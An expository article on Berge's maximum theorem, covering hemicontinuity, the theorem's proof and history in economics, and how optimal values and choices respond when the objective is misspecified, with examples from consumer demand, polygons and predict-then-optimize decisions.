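# Berge's maximum theorem and the stability of optimal choices when the objective changes

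## Optimal values, optimal choices and the question of their stability

Berge's maximum theorem describes how the solution of a maximization problem responds to small changes in the problem. Under suitable conditions, the best achievable score varies continuously, while the set of options that achieve it is continuous only in a weaker sense. The theorem is named after the French mathematician Claude Berge. Border (2010), in *Continuity of correspondences*, traces the underlying notions of continuity to Kuratowski and Bouligand, both writing in 1932, and lists Berge's 1959 work among the sources that collect most of the relevant theorems. Economists and control theorists often use the theorem. Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026), in *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, mention its use in demand theory, to study how a consumer's best purchases depend on prices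 and income, and in capital theory, to study how the best investment plan depends on the capital already in place.

### Choosing a point on a line

Suppose someone must choose a point x from the option set X, the line segment from −1 to 1. They want the highest available value of the objective, a function that gives each point a score. Let the score be θx, where θ is a parameter, a number the chooser does not control, such as a price or the slope of the ground. Changing θ changes the problem.

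If θ is positive, the best point is 1, which gives a value of θ. If θ is negative, the best point is −1, which gives a value of −θ. If θ is zero, every point gives a value of zero, so all of them are best. The optimal value is therefore |θ|, which is continuous but has a kink at zero. The set of points that attain the optimal value is called the optimal-choice set, or argmax. As θ increases through zero, this set changes from {−1} to the whole segment at zero, and then to {1}.

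The options themselves may also depend on the parameter, as when a consumer can afford fewer things after a price rise. Write Φ(θ) for the option set at θ and f(x, θ) for the objective. Then the optimal value and the optimal-choice set are

m(θ) = the least upper bound of f(x, θ) over all x in Φ(θ),

M(θ) = the set of all x in Φ(θ) with f(x, θ) = m(θ).

For the consumer, θ consists of prices and an income, and Φ(θ) is everything the income can buy at those prices. Columbia University's *Lecture 6* calls M demand and m derived utility, the satisfaction that the best affordable purchase yields.

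The optimal choices are treated as a set because ties arise even in simple problems. Wilkins (2024), in *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity*, works through a two-dimensional version of the same problem, choosing the point in a square that lies farthest in a given direction. For most directions the best point is a single corner, but when the direction is perpendicular to a side, every point on the side it points toward is best. A tie-break rule such as "take the midpoint" would force a single answer, but another rule would give another answer, and any discontinuity at the tie would then depend partly on the rule. Working with the whole set avoids this and also allows for cases where the set is empty. A rule that assigns a set to each value of a parameter is called a correspondence, and both Φ and M are correspondences.

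### When a best option exists

The problem of maximizing x on the open interval (0, 1), which excludes both endpoints, has no solution, because the point halfway between any x and 1 scores higher. The optimal value is 1, the least upper bound of the scores, but no choice attains it. Maximizing x on the half-line [0, ∞) also has no solution, since x + 1 always beats x, but here the scores have no finite upper bound. On the open interval, a chooser who settles for 0.999 gives up less than 0.001 compared with any alternative. On the half-line, no choice is even nearly best, because other choices exceed it by arbitrarily large amounts.

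Compactness rules out both failures. A set is compact if, whenever a family of open sets covers it (that is, their union contains it), finitely many of them already cover it. The lecture notes *Compactness, EVT, Correspondences* (2023) illustrate the definition with the same two sets, neither of which is compact. The intervals (1/n, 1), for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, together cover (0, 1), but any finite number of them miss the points below 1/N, where N is the largest n used. The intervals (−1, n) together cover the half-line, but any finite number of them miss everything beyond the largest n.

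In ordinary finite-dimensional space there is an easier test, the Heine-Borel theorem: a set is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded. Closed means that a sequence in the set cannot converge to a point outside it. The interval (0, 1) is bounded but not closed; the half-line is closed but not bounded. Any finite menu of options is compact. For proofs the most useful version concerns sequences: a set is compact when every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. (This is equivalent to the covering definition wherever distances are defined, which covers all the examples here.)

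With this in hand, the extreme value theorem says that a continuous objective on a non-empty compact option set has at least one best option. The argument is short:

1. Let m be the least upper bound of the scores, allowing for the moment that it might be infinite. Pick options x₁, x₂, x₃, … whose scores tend to m.
2. By compactness, some subsequence converges to an option x* that lies in the set.
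3. By continuity, the scores along that subsequence converge to the score of x*. They also converge to m. So the score of x* is m, which shows both that m is finite and that x* attains it.

The argument fails at step 2 on both the open interval, where 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converges to 1, which is not an option, and the half-line, where 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence. Step 3 needs continuity, and *Compactness, EVT, Correspondences* also gives an example without it, in which the options are the segment from −1 to 1 and the score is 1/x, except at 0, where it is 0. The option set is compact, but the scores grow without limit as x approaches 0 from the right.

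These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the function −x² has a maximum at 0 on the real line, which is not compact. Without compactness, a best option may still exist, but it is no longer guaranteed.

### Two ways for a set to vary continuously

A number varies continuously with a parameter if small changes in the parameter produce small changes in the number. For a set, continuity requires two conditions, because a set can change abruptly either by gaining members or by losing them.

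Let F be a correspondence and θ₀ a value of the parameter. F is upper hemicontinuous at θ₀ if a small move away from θ₀ adds no members far from the old ones. More exactly, for every distance r > 0, all members of F(θ) lie within r of some member of F(θ₀) once θ is close enough to θ₀. F is lower hemicontinuous at θ₀ if every old member still has a new member near it after a small move. That is, for each x₀ in F(θ₀) and every r > 0, some member of F(θ) lies within r of x₀ once θ is close enough to θ₀. A correspondence with both properties is continuous. If F(θ) always has exactly one member, the two properties are the same and reduce to the ordinary continuity of a function.

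*Correspondences* (Ciccarone, 2023) gives two examples that differ only at θ = 0. In the first, F₁(θ) is {0} when θ ≤ 0 and the segment [−1, 1] when θ > 0. Upper hemicontinuity fails at θ = 0 because an arbitrarily small step to the right expands the set from {0} to the whole segment. Lower hemicontinuity holds there because 0 remains in the set. In the second, F₂(θ) is {0} when θ < 0 and [−1, 1] when θ ≥ 0. At θ = 0, upper hemicontinuity holds, but lower hemicontinuity fails because an arbitrarily small step to the left removes every point of the segment except 0.

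Both notions have sequential versions, which most proofs use. Take any parameters θ₁, θ₂, … that converge to θ₀.

- *Upper.* However one picks a member xₙ from each F(θₙ), some subsequence of the xₙ converges to a member of F(θ₀).
- *Lower.* For each member x₀ of F(θ₀), one can pick members xₙ from F(θₙ), at least from some n onwards, that converge to x₀.

F₁ fails the upper test with θₙ = 1/n and xₙ = 1, because the limit 1 is not in F₁(0) = {0}. F₂ fails the lower test with θₙ = −1/n and x₀ = 1, because F₂(θₙ) = {0} for every n, so no choice of xₙ in F₂(θₙ) converges to 1.

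Textbooks usually define upper hemicontinuity through open sets: any open set that contains all of F(θ₀) must also contain all of F(θ) for θ near θ₀. When F(θ₀) is non-empty and compact, this definition is equivalent to the ones by distances and by sequences. Without compactness, the three are no longer equivalent. Ciccarone's example is the open interval (θ, θ + 1), which shifts smoothly as θ grows but fails the open-set definition at every θ, because the interval at θ₀ is itself an open set and does not contain the intervals at nearby θ. The constant correspondence (0, 1) satisfies the open-set definition but fails the sequence definition, since its members 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converge to 0, which lies outside the interval.

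In the line example, the optimal-choice set is the whole segment at θ = 0, and a small change in θ in either direction leaves only one endpoint. Like F₂, it is therefore upper hemicontinuous but not lower hemicontinuous at zero. A slight change in the options can have the same effect as a slight change in the objective. In an example from Cotrina and colleagues, the score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and then rises again. On the segment from 0 to 3, the points 1 and 3 tie for best. Extending the segment by 1/k, however large k is, makes the new endpoint the only best option. The optimal value rises by 1/k, and the optimal-choice set no longer contains 1 or any point near it.

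### Three ways for objectives to be close

So far the objective has changed through a parameter. In practice, the more common worry is that the specified objective V, which is actually maximized, differs from the true objective U, which one wants to maximize. Whether V is "approximately right" depends on how one measures the gap |U − V|.

Closeness at each option applies to a sequence of specified objectives V₁, V₂, V₃, … and means that the gap between Vₖ(x) and U(x) shrinks to zero as k grows, for each fixed option x. How large k must be to make the gap small may depend on x. Closeness on average means that the average gap over the options, with some chosen weights, is small. Uniform closeness means that the gap is at most the same small number ε at every option. The smallest such ε is the uniform error, which is the largest gap or, if there is no largest gap, the least upper bound of the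 gaps.

Uniform closeness implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other or uniform closeness. To see this, let the options be the points from 0 to 1, all equally weighted, and let U be zero everywhere. For k ≥ 2, each Vₖ below is zero except where described.

| Vₖ | Gap at each fixed option | Average gap | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1/k everywhere | shrinks to 0 | 1/k | 1/k |
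| Triangular spike of height 1, from 0 to 2/k | shrinks to 0 | 1/k | 1 |
| Triangular spike of height k, from 0 to 2/k | shrinks to 0 | 1 | k |
| Triangular spike of height 1 and width 2/k, centred on 1/2 | stays 1 at x = 1/2 | 1/k | 1 |

The true optimal value is 0 in every row. The optimal value of Vₖ approaches 0 only for the constant error. In the other rows, Vₖ is maximized at the tip of the spike, however narrow the spike is. The average gap is also a poor guide because it depends on how the options are weighted. Checking V against U on a sample of familiar options estimates the average gap over options of that kind, and the option that maximizes V need not be one of them.

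Even when V is uniformly close to U, a limit of best options can fail to be optimal if U is discontinuous. Cotrina and colleagues consider an objective U on [0, 1] that equals 1 at every rational number and 0 at every irrational one, and they set V equal to U, so the uniform error is zero. The decimal approximations to half the square root of 2 (0.7, 0.70, 0.707, 0.7071, …) are all best options, but their limit is irrational and has value 0. They therefore require what they call continuous convergence, which means that Vₖ(xₖ) tends to U(x) whenever the options xₖ tend to x. On a compact option set, this is equivalent to uniform convergence to a continuous objective.

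### The practical question

In practice, the objective being maximized is usually only nearly right, which raises the question of whether the result is nearly as good as it could have been. Cotrina and colleagues list inaccurate forecasts, imprecise measurements, rounding in the computation, and errors in the model itself, and they conclude that a computed solution is at best an approximation to the true one. *Good and Bad Optimization Models* (2021), a tutorial on sensitivity analysis, examines whether a decision would change significantly if the parameters were slightly different, since their true values may be unknown.

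Whether optimal choices are stable when the objective changes from U to V involves three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether the highest score under V is close to the highest score under U. The second is whether an option that maximizes V is close to one that maximizes U. The third is whether the loss is small, where the loss is the true value of the truly best option minus the true value of the option chosen, or U(best) − U(chosen).

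In the line example, suppose the true slope is 0.01 and the specified slope is −0.01. The optimal value is 0.01 in both cases, but the choices are 1 and −1, as far apart as the segment allows. The loss is only 0.01 − (−0.01) = 0.02, so a very different choice can be nearly harmless. A small difference in choice can also cause a large loss. If U(x) = −1000|x| and V has its peak at x = 0.01 instead of 0, the choice is off by 0.01 and the loss is 10. Agreement in optimal values is the least informative on its own. If two options score 1 and 0 under U and 0 and 1 under V, the optimal value is 1 under both, yet the maximizer of V picks the worse option. Someone who cares about results needs to know the loss, which has to be calculated separately because Berge's theorem is about values and choices.

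## What the maximum theorem says and how it is proved

Berge's theorem concerns a family of maximization problems, one for each value of a parameter θ. Suppose that the objective f(x, θ) is jointly continuous in the option and the parameter, that every option set Φ(θ) is non-empty and compact, and that Φ is continuous, meaning both upper and lower hemicontinuous. Then:

- the optimal value m(θ) is a continuous function of θ;
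- every optimal-choice set M(θ) is non-empty and compact;
- M is upper hemicontinuous.

The set of best options need not be lower hemicontinuous, even though the set of available options is assumed to be. A small change in θ can therefore remove best options, as it does in the line example. If there is exactly one best option at every θ, the choice varies continuously with θ, as the value does.

Joint continuity means that f(xₙ, θₙ) converges to f(x₀, θ₀) whenever xₙ converges to x₀ and θₙ converges to θ₀. This is stronger than continuity in each variable separately. For example, let x and θ lie between 0 and 1, and let f(x, θ) = 2xθ/(x² + θ²), with f(0, 0) = 0. This function is continuous in each variable when the other is fixed. At θ = 0, every option scores 0. At any positive θ, the option x = θ scores 1, the highest possible score because 2xθ is never more than x² + θ². This best option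 approaches 0 as θ shrinks, but its score stays at 1. The optimal value therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as θ increases from 0, even though the option set is compact and never changes.

The theorem also holds when options and parameters are not numbers or points in ordinary space. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld, 2013) states it for Hausdorff spaces, in which any two distinct points have non-overlapping open sets around them. The paper minimizes a cost, which is the same as maximizing its negative, and later replaces compactness with a condition on the objective. *Berge's maximum theorem* (Delatte, 2022) states the theorem for topological spaces in general.

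### Berge, Debreu and consumer demand

Berge published the theorem in 1959 in *Espaces topologiques: fonctions multivoques*, and E. M. Patterson's English translation, *Topological Spaces*, followed in 1963. According to Wilkins (2018), in *Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, Berge had written his doctoral thesis on games and already published a book on games with n players. Wilkins also describes the preface to the 1959 book, where Berge complained that most textbooks ignored problems from probability, statistics, linear programming, cybernetics and economics, and offered a systematic treatment of multi-valued functions (correspondences) as a remedy.

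Berge's statement of the theorem looks narrower than the modern one because the objective depends only on the option, and the parameter enters only through the option set. Wilkins points out, however, that in the first sentence of the proof the objective is a function of both. Replacing each option x with the pair (θ, x) makes the score f(x, θ) depend only on the enlarged option, so the modern theorem follows from Berge's version.

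Berge's vocabulary can also mislead a modern reader, because his "upper semi-continuous" means both upper hemicontinuous and compact-valued. According to a textbook footnote that Wilkins quotes, J. C. Moore found five slightly different definitions of upper semicontinuity among economists.

In the same year, the economist Gérard Debreu stated a version of the theorem in *Theory of Value* for options that all lie in one compact subset of Euclidean space. He interpreted the parameter as an agent's environment and Φ(θ) as the set of actions available in that environment. He wrote that proving the value is continuous "should not be attempted", though the proof is only a few lines long.

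Debreu already had the main idea in 1952. He needed it to extend a theorem of John Nash, as Dasgupta and Maskin (2015) explain in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*. Nash had proved that every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium, a combination of strategies, possibly randomized, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In Nash's games, the strategies available to a player never depend on what the others do. Debreu dropped this restriction because a shopper's affordable baskets depend on prices and wages that other people's behaviour determines. Both proofs use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires best responses to be upper hemicontinuous in what the others do. Debreu derived this property from the assumption that each player's set of available strategies varies continuously with the others' choices, and Dasgupta and Maskin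 call his use of lower hemicontinuity the novel part of the argument.

So Debreu had the theorem's conclusion about choices, for ordinary finite-dimensional space, seven years before Berge's book. The conclusion about values follows from it almost immediately, as shown below. Berge contributed the general topological form and the systematic theory around it.

Consumer demand was the first major use. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, used the 1952 result to prove that, under stated conditions, some set of prices makes supply match demand in every market, except that goods priced at zero may be left over. The proof needs demand to be upper hemicontinuous, which means that as prices approach a limit, any limit of consumers' best purchases is a best purchase at the limiting prices. Lecture notes from Trinity College give the modern version, which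 assumes that prices and wealth are positive and that utility is continuous, strictly increasing and quasi-concave (a mixture of two bundles of goods is never worse than the worse of the two). The maximum theorem then implies that the utility of the best affordable bundle is continuous and that demand is upper hemicontinuous. Because utility is quasi-concave, any mixture of two best bundles is a best bundle, which Kakutani's theorem also requires.

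### The proof

Wilkins proves the theorem with open sets. The proof here follows the same order but uses sequences, which make it shorter. Let θ₀ be a parameter value and let θ₁, θ₂, … be any sequence that converges to it.

M(θ) is never empty, by the extreme value theorem. It is also compact, because it is a closed subset of the compact set Φ(θ). If a sequence of best options converges, its limit lies in Φ(θ) and has the same score by continuity, so the limit is also a best option.

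Upper hemicontinuity of the options stops the value from jumping up. Suppose it did, so that for some ε > 0, m(θₙ) was at least m(θ₀) + ε for infinitely many n. Keep only those n, and let xₙ be a best option at θₙ. Upper hemicontinuity gives a subsequence of the xₙ that converges to an option x* in Φ(θ₀), and joint continuity implies that the scores f(xₙ, θₙ) along it converge to f(x*, θ₀). Each of those scores is at least m(θ₀) + ε, so f(x*, θ₀) is too. This is a contradiction, because x* is available at θ₀, where no option scores above m(θ₀).

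Lower hemicontinuity stops the optimal value from jumping down. Let x₀ be a best option at θ₀. By lower hemicontinuity, there are options xₙ in Φ(θₙ), for all large enough n, that converge to x₀. The optimal value m(θₙ) is at least f(xₙ, θₙ), which converges to f(x₀, θ₀) = m(θ₀). So for any ε > 0, m(θₙ) is above m(θ₀) − ε once n is large enough. Together with the bound from above, this makes m continuous at θ₀.

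It remains to show that the optimal-choice set is upper hemicontinuous. Let Ψ(θ) be the set of all options x, available or not, with f(x, θ) = m(θ). The graph of Ψ, the set of pairs (θ, x) with x in Ψ(θ), is closed. To see this, suppose θₙ converges to θ₀, xₙ converges to x*, and f(xₙ, θₙ) = m(θₙ) for every n. The left side converges to f(x*, θ₀) because f is continuous, and the right side converges to m(θ₀) because m is continuous. Hence f(x*, θ₀) = m(θ₀).

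Now take a best option xₙ at each θₙ. All of them are available, so some subsequence converges to an option x* in Φ(θ₀). All of them also lie in Ψ(θₙ), so x* lies in Ψ(θ₀). An available option that scores m(θ₀) is a best option, so x* is in M(θ₀). This is exactly the sequential test for upper hemicontinuity of M. ∎

The last step relies on the continuity of m, and therefore on both upper and lower hemicontinuity of the options. The role of lower hemicontinuity is easier to see in the 1952 argument, as Dasgupta and Maskin present it. Let θₙ converge to θ₀, and let best options xₙ at θₙ converge to an option x*, which is available at θ₀ by upper hemicontinuity. If x* were not best there, some available option x̂ would score strictly more. By lower hemicontinuity, there would then be options x̂ₙ, available at θₙ, that converge to x̂. Since the objective is continuous, x̂ₙ would score more than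 xₙ at θₙ for large n, which is impossible because xₙ is best.

This argument does not use m, but it implies that m is continuous. Along the subsequence, m(θₙ) = f(xₙ, θₙ) converges to f(x*, θ₀) = m(θ₀). By the same reasoning, every subsequence of m(θₙ) has a further subsequence that converges to m(θ₀), so the whole sequence converges to m(θ₀).

Neither version of the proof shows that M is lower hemicontinuous. If x₀ is a best option at θ₀, some options available at θₙ are near x₀ and have scores close to m(θₙ). But they may not belong to M(θₙ), which contains only options with scores exactly equal to m(θₙ).

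The two halves of the proof that m is continuous also use different halves of the objective's continuity. Upper semicontinuity, which means that a limit of options never scores less than the limit of their scores, is enough to rule out a jump up. The opposite property, lower semicontinuity, is enough to rule out a jump down. Only upper semicontinuity is needed for a best option to exist. *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* states that an upper semicontinuous function on a compact subset of the real line has a maximum. For example, on [0, 1], a score of 1 at x = 1/2 and 0 elsewhere is upper semicontinuous and has a maximum. A score of x for x < 1 and 0 at x = 1 is not upper semicontinuous and has no maximum.

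### Option sets that change suddenly

Let the score be x for every θ, so that only the options change. Suppose Φ(0) = [0, 1] and Φ(θ) = {0} for every other θ. The optimal value then drops from 1 at θ = 0 to 0 everywhere else. Like Ciccarone's F₂, Φ is upper but not lower hemicontinuous at zero.

If the two sets are reversed, so that Φ(0) = {0} and Φ(θ) = [0, 1] for every other θ, the optimal value jumps from 0 at θ = 0 to 1 everywhere else. Like F₁, Φ is lower but not upper hemicontinuous at 0, because option 1 is best at θ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … but is not available at θ = 0.

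The conclusion about choices also fails in both examples. When the options shrink from [0, 1] at θ = 0 to {0} elsewhere, 0 is the best option away from θ = 0 because it is the only one. The limit of these best options is 0, which is available at θ = 0 but not best there. Upper hemicontinuity of the options therefore does not by itself guarantee upper hemicontinuity of the best options.

An option set can shrink to a single point without breaking continuity, provided it shrinks gradually. In an example from *The Theorem of the Maximum* (Torres, 2014), the options at θ are the numbers from 0 to θ². At θ = 0 the only option is 0, and when θ is near 0 every option is close to 0. If the objective function is x, the best option and the optimal value are both θ², which is continuous in θ.

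In applications, upper hemicontinuity is usually the easier half to check. Most option sets come from constraints of the form "this quantity is at most that one", where both quantities vary continuously. If xₙ satisfies such constraints at θₙ, and both sequences converge, then the limit option satisfies the constraints at the limit parameter, so the graph of Φ is closed. If all the option sets also lie inside one compact set, every sequence of available options has a convergent subsequence, and upper hemicontinuity follows. Debreu assumed such a compact set in *Theory of Value*, so he could define upper semicontinuity by a closed graph.

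Lower hemicontinuity needs a separate argument, because a constraint may leave no slack. For example, the constraint θx ≤ 0, with x in [0, 1] and θ ≥ 0, allows every x when θ = 0 but only x = 0 when θ is positive. The option set collapses as in the earlier example, even though the constraint is continuous.

### A consumer with no money

The constraint θx ≤ 0 is also the budget constraint of a consumer with zero wealth who faces a price of θ. Suppose there are two goods, and the consumer can take at most one unit of each. The first costs 1 per unit, the second costs θ per unit, and the consumer cares only about the second. When θ is positive, they can afford neither good. When θ = 0, the second good is free, so they take one unit. The optimal value is therefore 0 at every positive price and 1 at a price of zero.

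The jump disappears if the consumer has a little wealth. With wealth 0.01, the consumer can buy 0.01/θ units of the second good, up to the limit of one. The optimal value is 1 for every price up to 0.01 and falls continuously at higher prices. It is 0.5 at a price of 0.02 and 0.1 at a price of 0.1.

The general result is similar. In the notes from Trinity College, the budget set with no limit on quantities is neither upper nor lower hemicontinuous once zero prices and zero wealth are allowed. Upper hemicontinuity fails because a free good makes the set unbounded. With a limit on the quantity of each good, the budget set is compact and upper hemicontinuous everywhere, and lower hemicontinuous wherever wealth is positive.

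Arrow and Debreu prove lower hemicontinuity when the consumer's wealth exceeds the cost of the cheapest bundle the consumer could live on, a condition that also covers people who sell their labour. Let x be an affordable bundle, and let prices and wealth change slightly.

1. If x costs less than the consumer's wealth, it is still affordable after a small enough change, so x itself serves as the nearby option.
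2. If x uses up all the wealth, take a bundle x′ that costs strictly less, which exists by assumption. Consider the mixtures λx + (1 − λ)x′ with λ between 0 and 1, and choose the largest λ for which the mixture is affordable at the new prices. As the new prices and wealth approach the old ones, this λ approaches 1, so the mixtures converge to x.

A consumer with no money has no cheaper bundle x′, so the argument fails. To rule this out, Arrow and Debreu first assume that each person could live off what they own and still have some of every good left to sell. They call this assumption "clearly unrealistic", and in a second theorem they replace it with the less demanding assumption that each person can supply some type of labour that is always productive.

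Arrow and Debreu also describe how an equilibrium can fail to exist without such an assumption. Suppose production needs labour and a scarce resource in fixed proportions, so that firms can use only a limited number of workers. At every positive wage, more people may offer work than firms can employ. At a wage of zero, nobody offers work, though firms would still like workers. No wage makes labour supply equal demand, and they attribute this to the discontinuity of labour supply as the real wage reaches zero.

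The requirement that Φ(θ) be non-empty caused them a smaller difficulty. A consumer in their model receives a share of firms' profits, and at some prices and production plans these could be losses large enough to leave no affordable bundle. They therefore count a consumer's total profit income as zero whenever it would be negative, and then show that this makes no difference at an equilibrium, because no firm makes a loss there.

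### The objective as the parameter

The parameter can be the objective itself, not only a number such as a price. For a fixed compact option set X, the parameter then ranges over all continuous objectives on X, and the distance between two objectives is their uniform error.

The hypotheses are then easy to check. The option set never changes, so it is continuous. The function to be maximized takes an option x and an objective V and returns the score V(x). To see that it is jointly continuous, suppose that xₙ converges to x and that Vₙ converges to V with uniform errors εₙ that shrink to zero. Then

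|Vₙ(xₙ) − V(x)| ≤ |Vₙ(xₙ) − V(xₙ)| + |V(xₙ) − V(x)|.

The first term on the right is at most εₙ, and the second shrinks to zero because V is continuous.

So the theorem covers every uniformly small change in the objective. For a true objective U and any distance r > 0, there is some ε > 0 such that every best option of any continuous V within ε of U lies within r of a best option of U. The theorem does not give the size of ε, which depends on both U and r. If an option more than r from every best option scores only 0.001 less than they do, ε must be below 0.0005, because a larger error could lower the scores of the best options and raise the distant option's score enough to reverse their order.

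伊藤 (Ito), in *maximum theorem のある拡張について* ("On an Extension of the Maximum Theorem"), lets the objective and the whole correspondence of option sets vary together. The proof follows the 1952 argument. If a limit of best options were not best, a better option would have available neighbours that eventually beat options supposed to be best. Ito writes that work in the 1960s and 1970s seemed to have nearly exhausted results of this kind, and describes the paper's contribution as determining how far the option sets may vary.

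When the option set is fixed and compact, the usual version with a parameter θ is a special case of this one. Joint continuity of f then implies that f(x, θ) is uniformly close to f(x, θ₀) whenever θ is close to θ₀. The proof applies the theorem to the error itself. Let

h(x, θ) = |f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)|,

and maximize h over X. Since h is jointly continuous, its maximum, which is the uniform error, varies continuously with θ. At θ₀ it is zero, so it is below any given ε once θ is near enough to θ₀. Only the part of the proof that excludes a jump up is needed here.

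Compactness and joint continuity both matter. The function 2xθ/(x² + θ²) is defined on a compact option set but is not jointly continuous, and its maximum distance from the zero function is 1 for every θ between 0 and 1. The function θx is jointly continuous on the half-line [0, ∞), which is not compact, and its distance from the zero function is unbounded for every positive θ.

This argument is useful when θ can be brought arbitrarily close to θ₀. When the specified objective V and the true objective U are both fixed, there is no limit to take, and continuity alone does not bound the gap between them. Bounding the uniform error then requires analysing how V was built or checking the error over the whole option set.

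### How far the optimal value can move

Once there is such a bound, the effect on the optimal value follows without any help from the theorem. Suppose that |U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε for every option x, and write sup U for the optimal value under U, whether or not any option attains it. For every x,

V(x) ≤ U(x) + ε ≤ sup U + ε.

So sup U + ε is an upper bound for all the scores under V, and sup V cannot exceed it. Exchanging U and V gives the inequality in the other direction. Therefore, whenever the optimal values are finite,

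|sup U − sup V| ≤ ε.

If one of them is infinite, so is the other. If both objectives have best options, the inequality becomes |max U − max V| ≤ ε.

This argument uses neither continuity nor compactness, and it does not need a notion of distance between the options, which could be essays or business plans. The bound holds even for an objective as irregular as a function that takes one value on the rational numbers and another on the irrationals. The argument does need a bound on the error that holds at every option, not just on average.

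No smaller bound holds in general, because adding ε to every score raises the optimal value by exactly ε. Sometimes the optimal value may move much less. In the line example, slopes of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same optimal value, although the uniform error between them is 0.02.

A similar bound covers changes in the option set. Suppose that U changes by at most L per unit of distance between options, and that every option in the old set has an option in the new set within distance r, and the reverse. If the objective also changes from U to V, with uniform error at most ε over all the options in both sets, the optimal value changes by at most ε + Lr. For a fall in value, take an old option x whose score is as close as one likes to the old optimal value, and a new option x′ within r of it. Then

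V(x′) ≥ U(x′) − ε ≥ U(x) − Lr − ε.

To bound a rise in the optimal value, we take a new option x′ with V(x′) close to the new optimal value, and an old option x within r of x′. Then U(x) is at least V(x′) − ε − Lr.

In Cotrina and colleagues' example of the lengthened segment, this bound equals the actual rise in the optimal value. The score has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, so L = 1, while ε = 0 and r = 1/k.

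## Why the optimal choice can jump

The maximum theorem guarantees a continuous optimal value but only an upper hemicontinuous set of best options. The line example, with score θx on the segment from −1 to 1, shows that this set need not be continuous. The optimal value |θ| is continuous, but the best option switches from −1 to 1 as θ rises through zero, and at zero every option ties.

Lower hemicontinuity fails at zero for every x₀ in the segment M(0), because no x₀ is the limit of the best options as θ approaches zero from both sides. If x₀ is not 1, take θ = 1/n, where the only best option is 1. If x₀ is 1, take θ = −1/n, where the only best option is −1.

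No tie-breaking rule can remove the jump. Such a rule picks one option s(θ) from each set of optimal choices M(θ), and it matters only at θ = 0. Under any rule, s(θ) = −1 for θ < 0 and s(θ) = 1 for θ > 0, so a continuous s would need s(0) to equal both −1 and 1. Choosing the midpoint at the tie replaces one jump of length 2 with two jumps of length 1. Tossing a coin at the tie does not remove the jump either, although randomizing between nearly tied options as well can make the choice probabilities change gradually.

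A failure of lower hemicontinuity does not always force a jump. Suppose the score is |θx| on the same segment. The optimal value is again |θ|, but now both −1 and 1 are best whenever θ is not zero. Lower hemicontinuity fails at zero because 0 belongs to M(0) but has no best option near it once θ moves away from zero. Yet 1 is a best option at every θ, so the choice can stay there. Holá and Čapka (2025), in *On topological properties of Argmin multifunction*, use the term "almost lower semicontinuous" for the property that makes this possible. It requires that at least one of the original best options, though perhaps not all of them, still has best options near it after a small change in θ.

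The rule works for |θx| only because the family of objectives is narrow. Suppose instead that the objective can change to any nearby continuous function, and that x and y are both best under U. Subtracting a small multiple of each option's distance to x from its score makes x the only best option. Doing the same with the distance to y makes y the only best option. Whatever a tie-breaking rule picks under U, at least one of these changes moves the choice to a different option, however small the change is. The choice therefore jumps at every tie when all continuous objectives are allowed.

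### Corners of a polygon

Suppose someone can divide a budget of 1 between two projects and may leave some of it unspent. The option set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is ax + by, where a and b are the returns per unit spent. If the returns are 1.01 and 1.00, the best choice is to spend everything on the first project. If the first return falls to 0.99, the best choice switches to spending everything on the second, although the optimal value falls only from 1.01 to 1.00. When both returns equal 1, every way of spending the full budget is optimal.

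A linear score rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along a straight line, so a point between two other options can be best only if the score is constant along the segment joining them. At least one corner is therefore always among the best options. Bauer's maximum principle extends this result beyond polygons. *Extension Of The Bauer's Maximum Principle For Compact Metrizable Sets* (Bachir, 2018) states that a convex, upper semicontinuous function on a compact convex set attains its maximum at some extreme point, meaning a point that does not lie strictly between two others in the set.

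A linear score c·x rises fastest in the direction of c. Bolte, Daniilidis and Lewis, in *Generic Optimality Conditions for Semi-Algebraic Convex Programs*, use the normal cone to describe which directions make a given point the best choice. The point x̄ is best exactly when c·(x − x̄) ≤ 0 for every option x. At a corner of a polygon, the vectors c that satisfy this condition fill a wedge. The choice stays at that corner while c turns within the wedge, then jumps the full length of a side to the next corner once c turns past the wedge's edge.

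For a regular polygon with n corners on a circle of radius 1, each corner is optimal over a 360/n degree range of directions of c. When c rotates past the end of that range, the optimal choice jumps to the next corner, a distance of 2 sin(180°/n). This distance is about 1.41 for a square and 0.31 for a polygon with 20 corners. With more corners, the jumps become shorter and more frequent, and on a full disc the optimal choice turns smoothly with c.

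The optimal value on a polygon is the largest score c·v among the corners v. It is linear in c within each wedge and has a kink where two wedges meet, just as |θ| has a kink at zero. More generally, Bolte and colleagues use the fact that on any compact convex set, the optimal value of a linear objective is differentiable at c exactly when the best option is unique.

### Decisions from predicted costs

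Route planners often predict the travel time on each road and then compute the quickest route as if the predictions were exact. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) study this two-step procedure in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* for problems with a linear cost and a compact convex option set. They judge a prediction by the true cost of the decision it leads to, minus the lowest true cost available, which is the loss defined earlier with costs in place of scores. They point out that this loss may be discontinuous in the prediction because the computed decision may jump when the prediction changes slightly.

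Elmachtoub and Grigas's simplest case is essentially the line example. The decision is a number from −1/2 to 1/2, and the true cost per unit is either −1 or 1. The loss is 0 if the predicted cost has the right sign and 1 otherwise. If the true cost is 1, predictions of 0.001 and 1,000 lead to the same decision and a loss of 0, but a prediction of −0.001 gives a loss of 1. They observe that this loss is the standard way to count errors when sorting cases into two classes, so ordinary classification is a special case of their problem.

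Ties also complicate the definition of the loss. If it were defined using the tied decision with the lowest true cost, a model could predict a cost of zero for everything. Every decision would then tie, and the model would earn a perfect loss of zero whatever the true costs were. The loss is therefore defined using the tied decision with the highest true cost.

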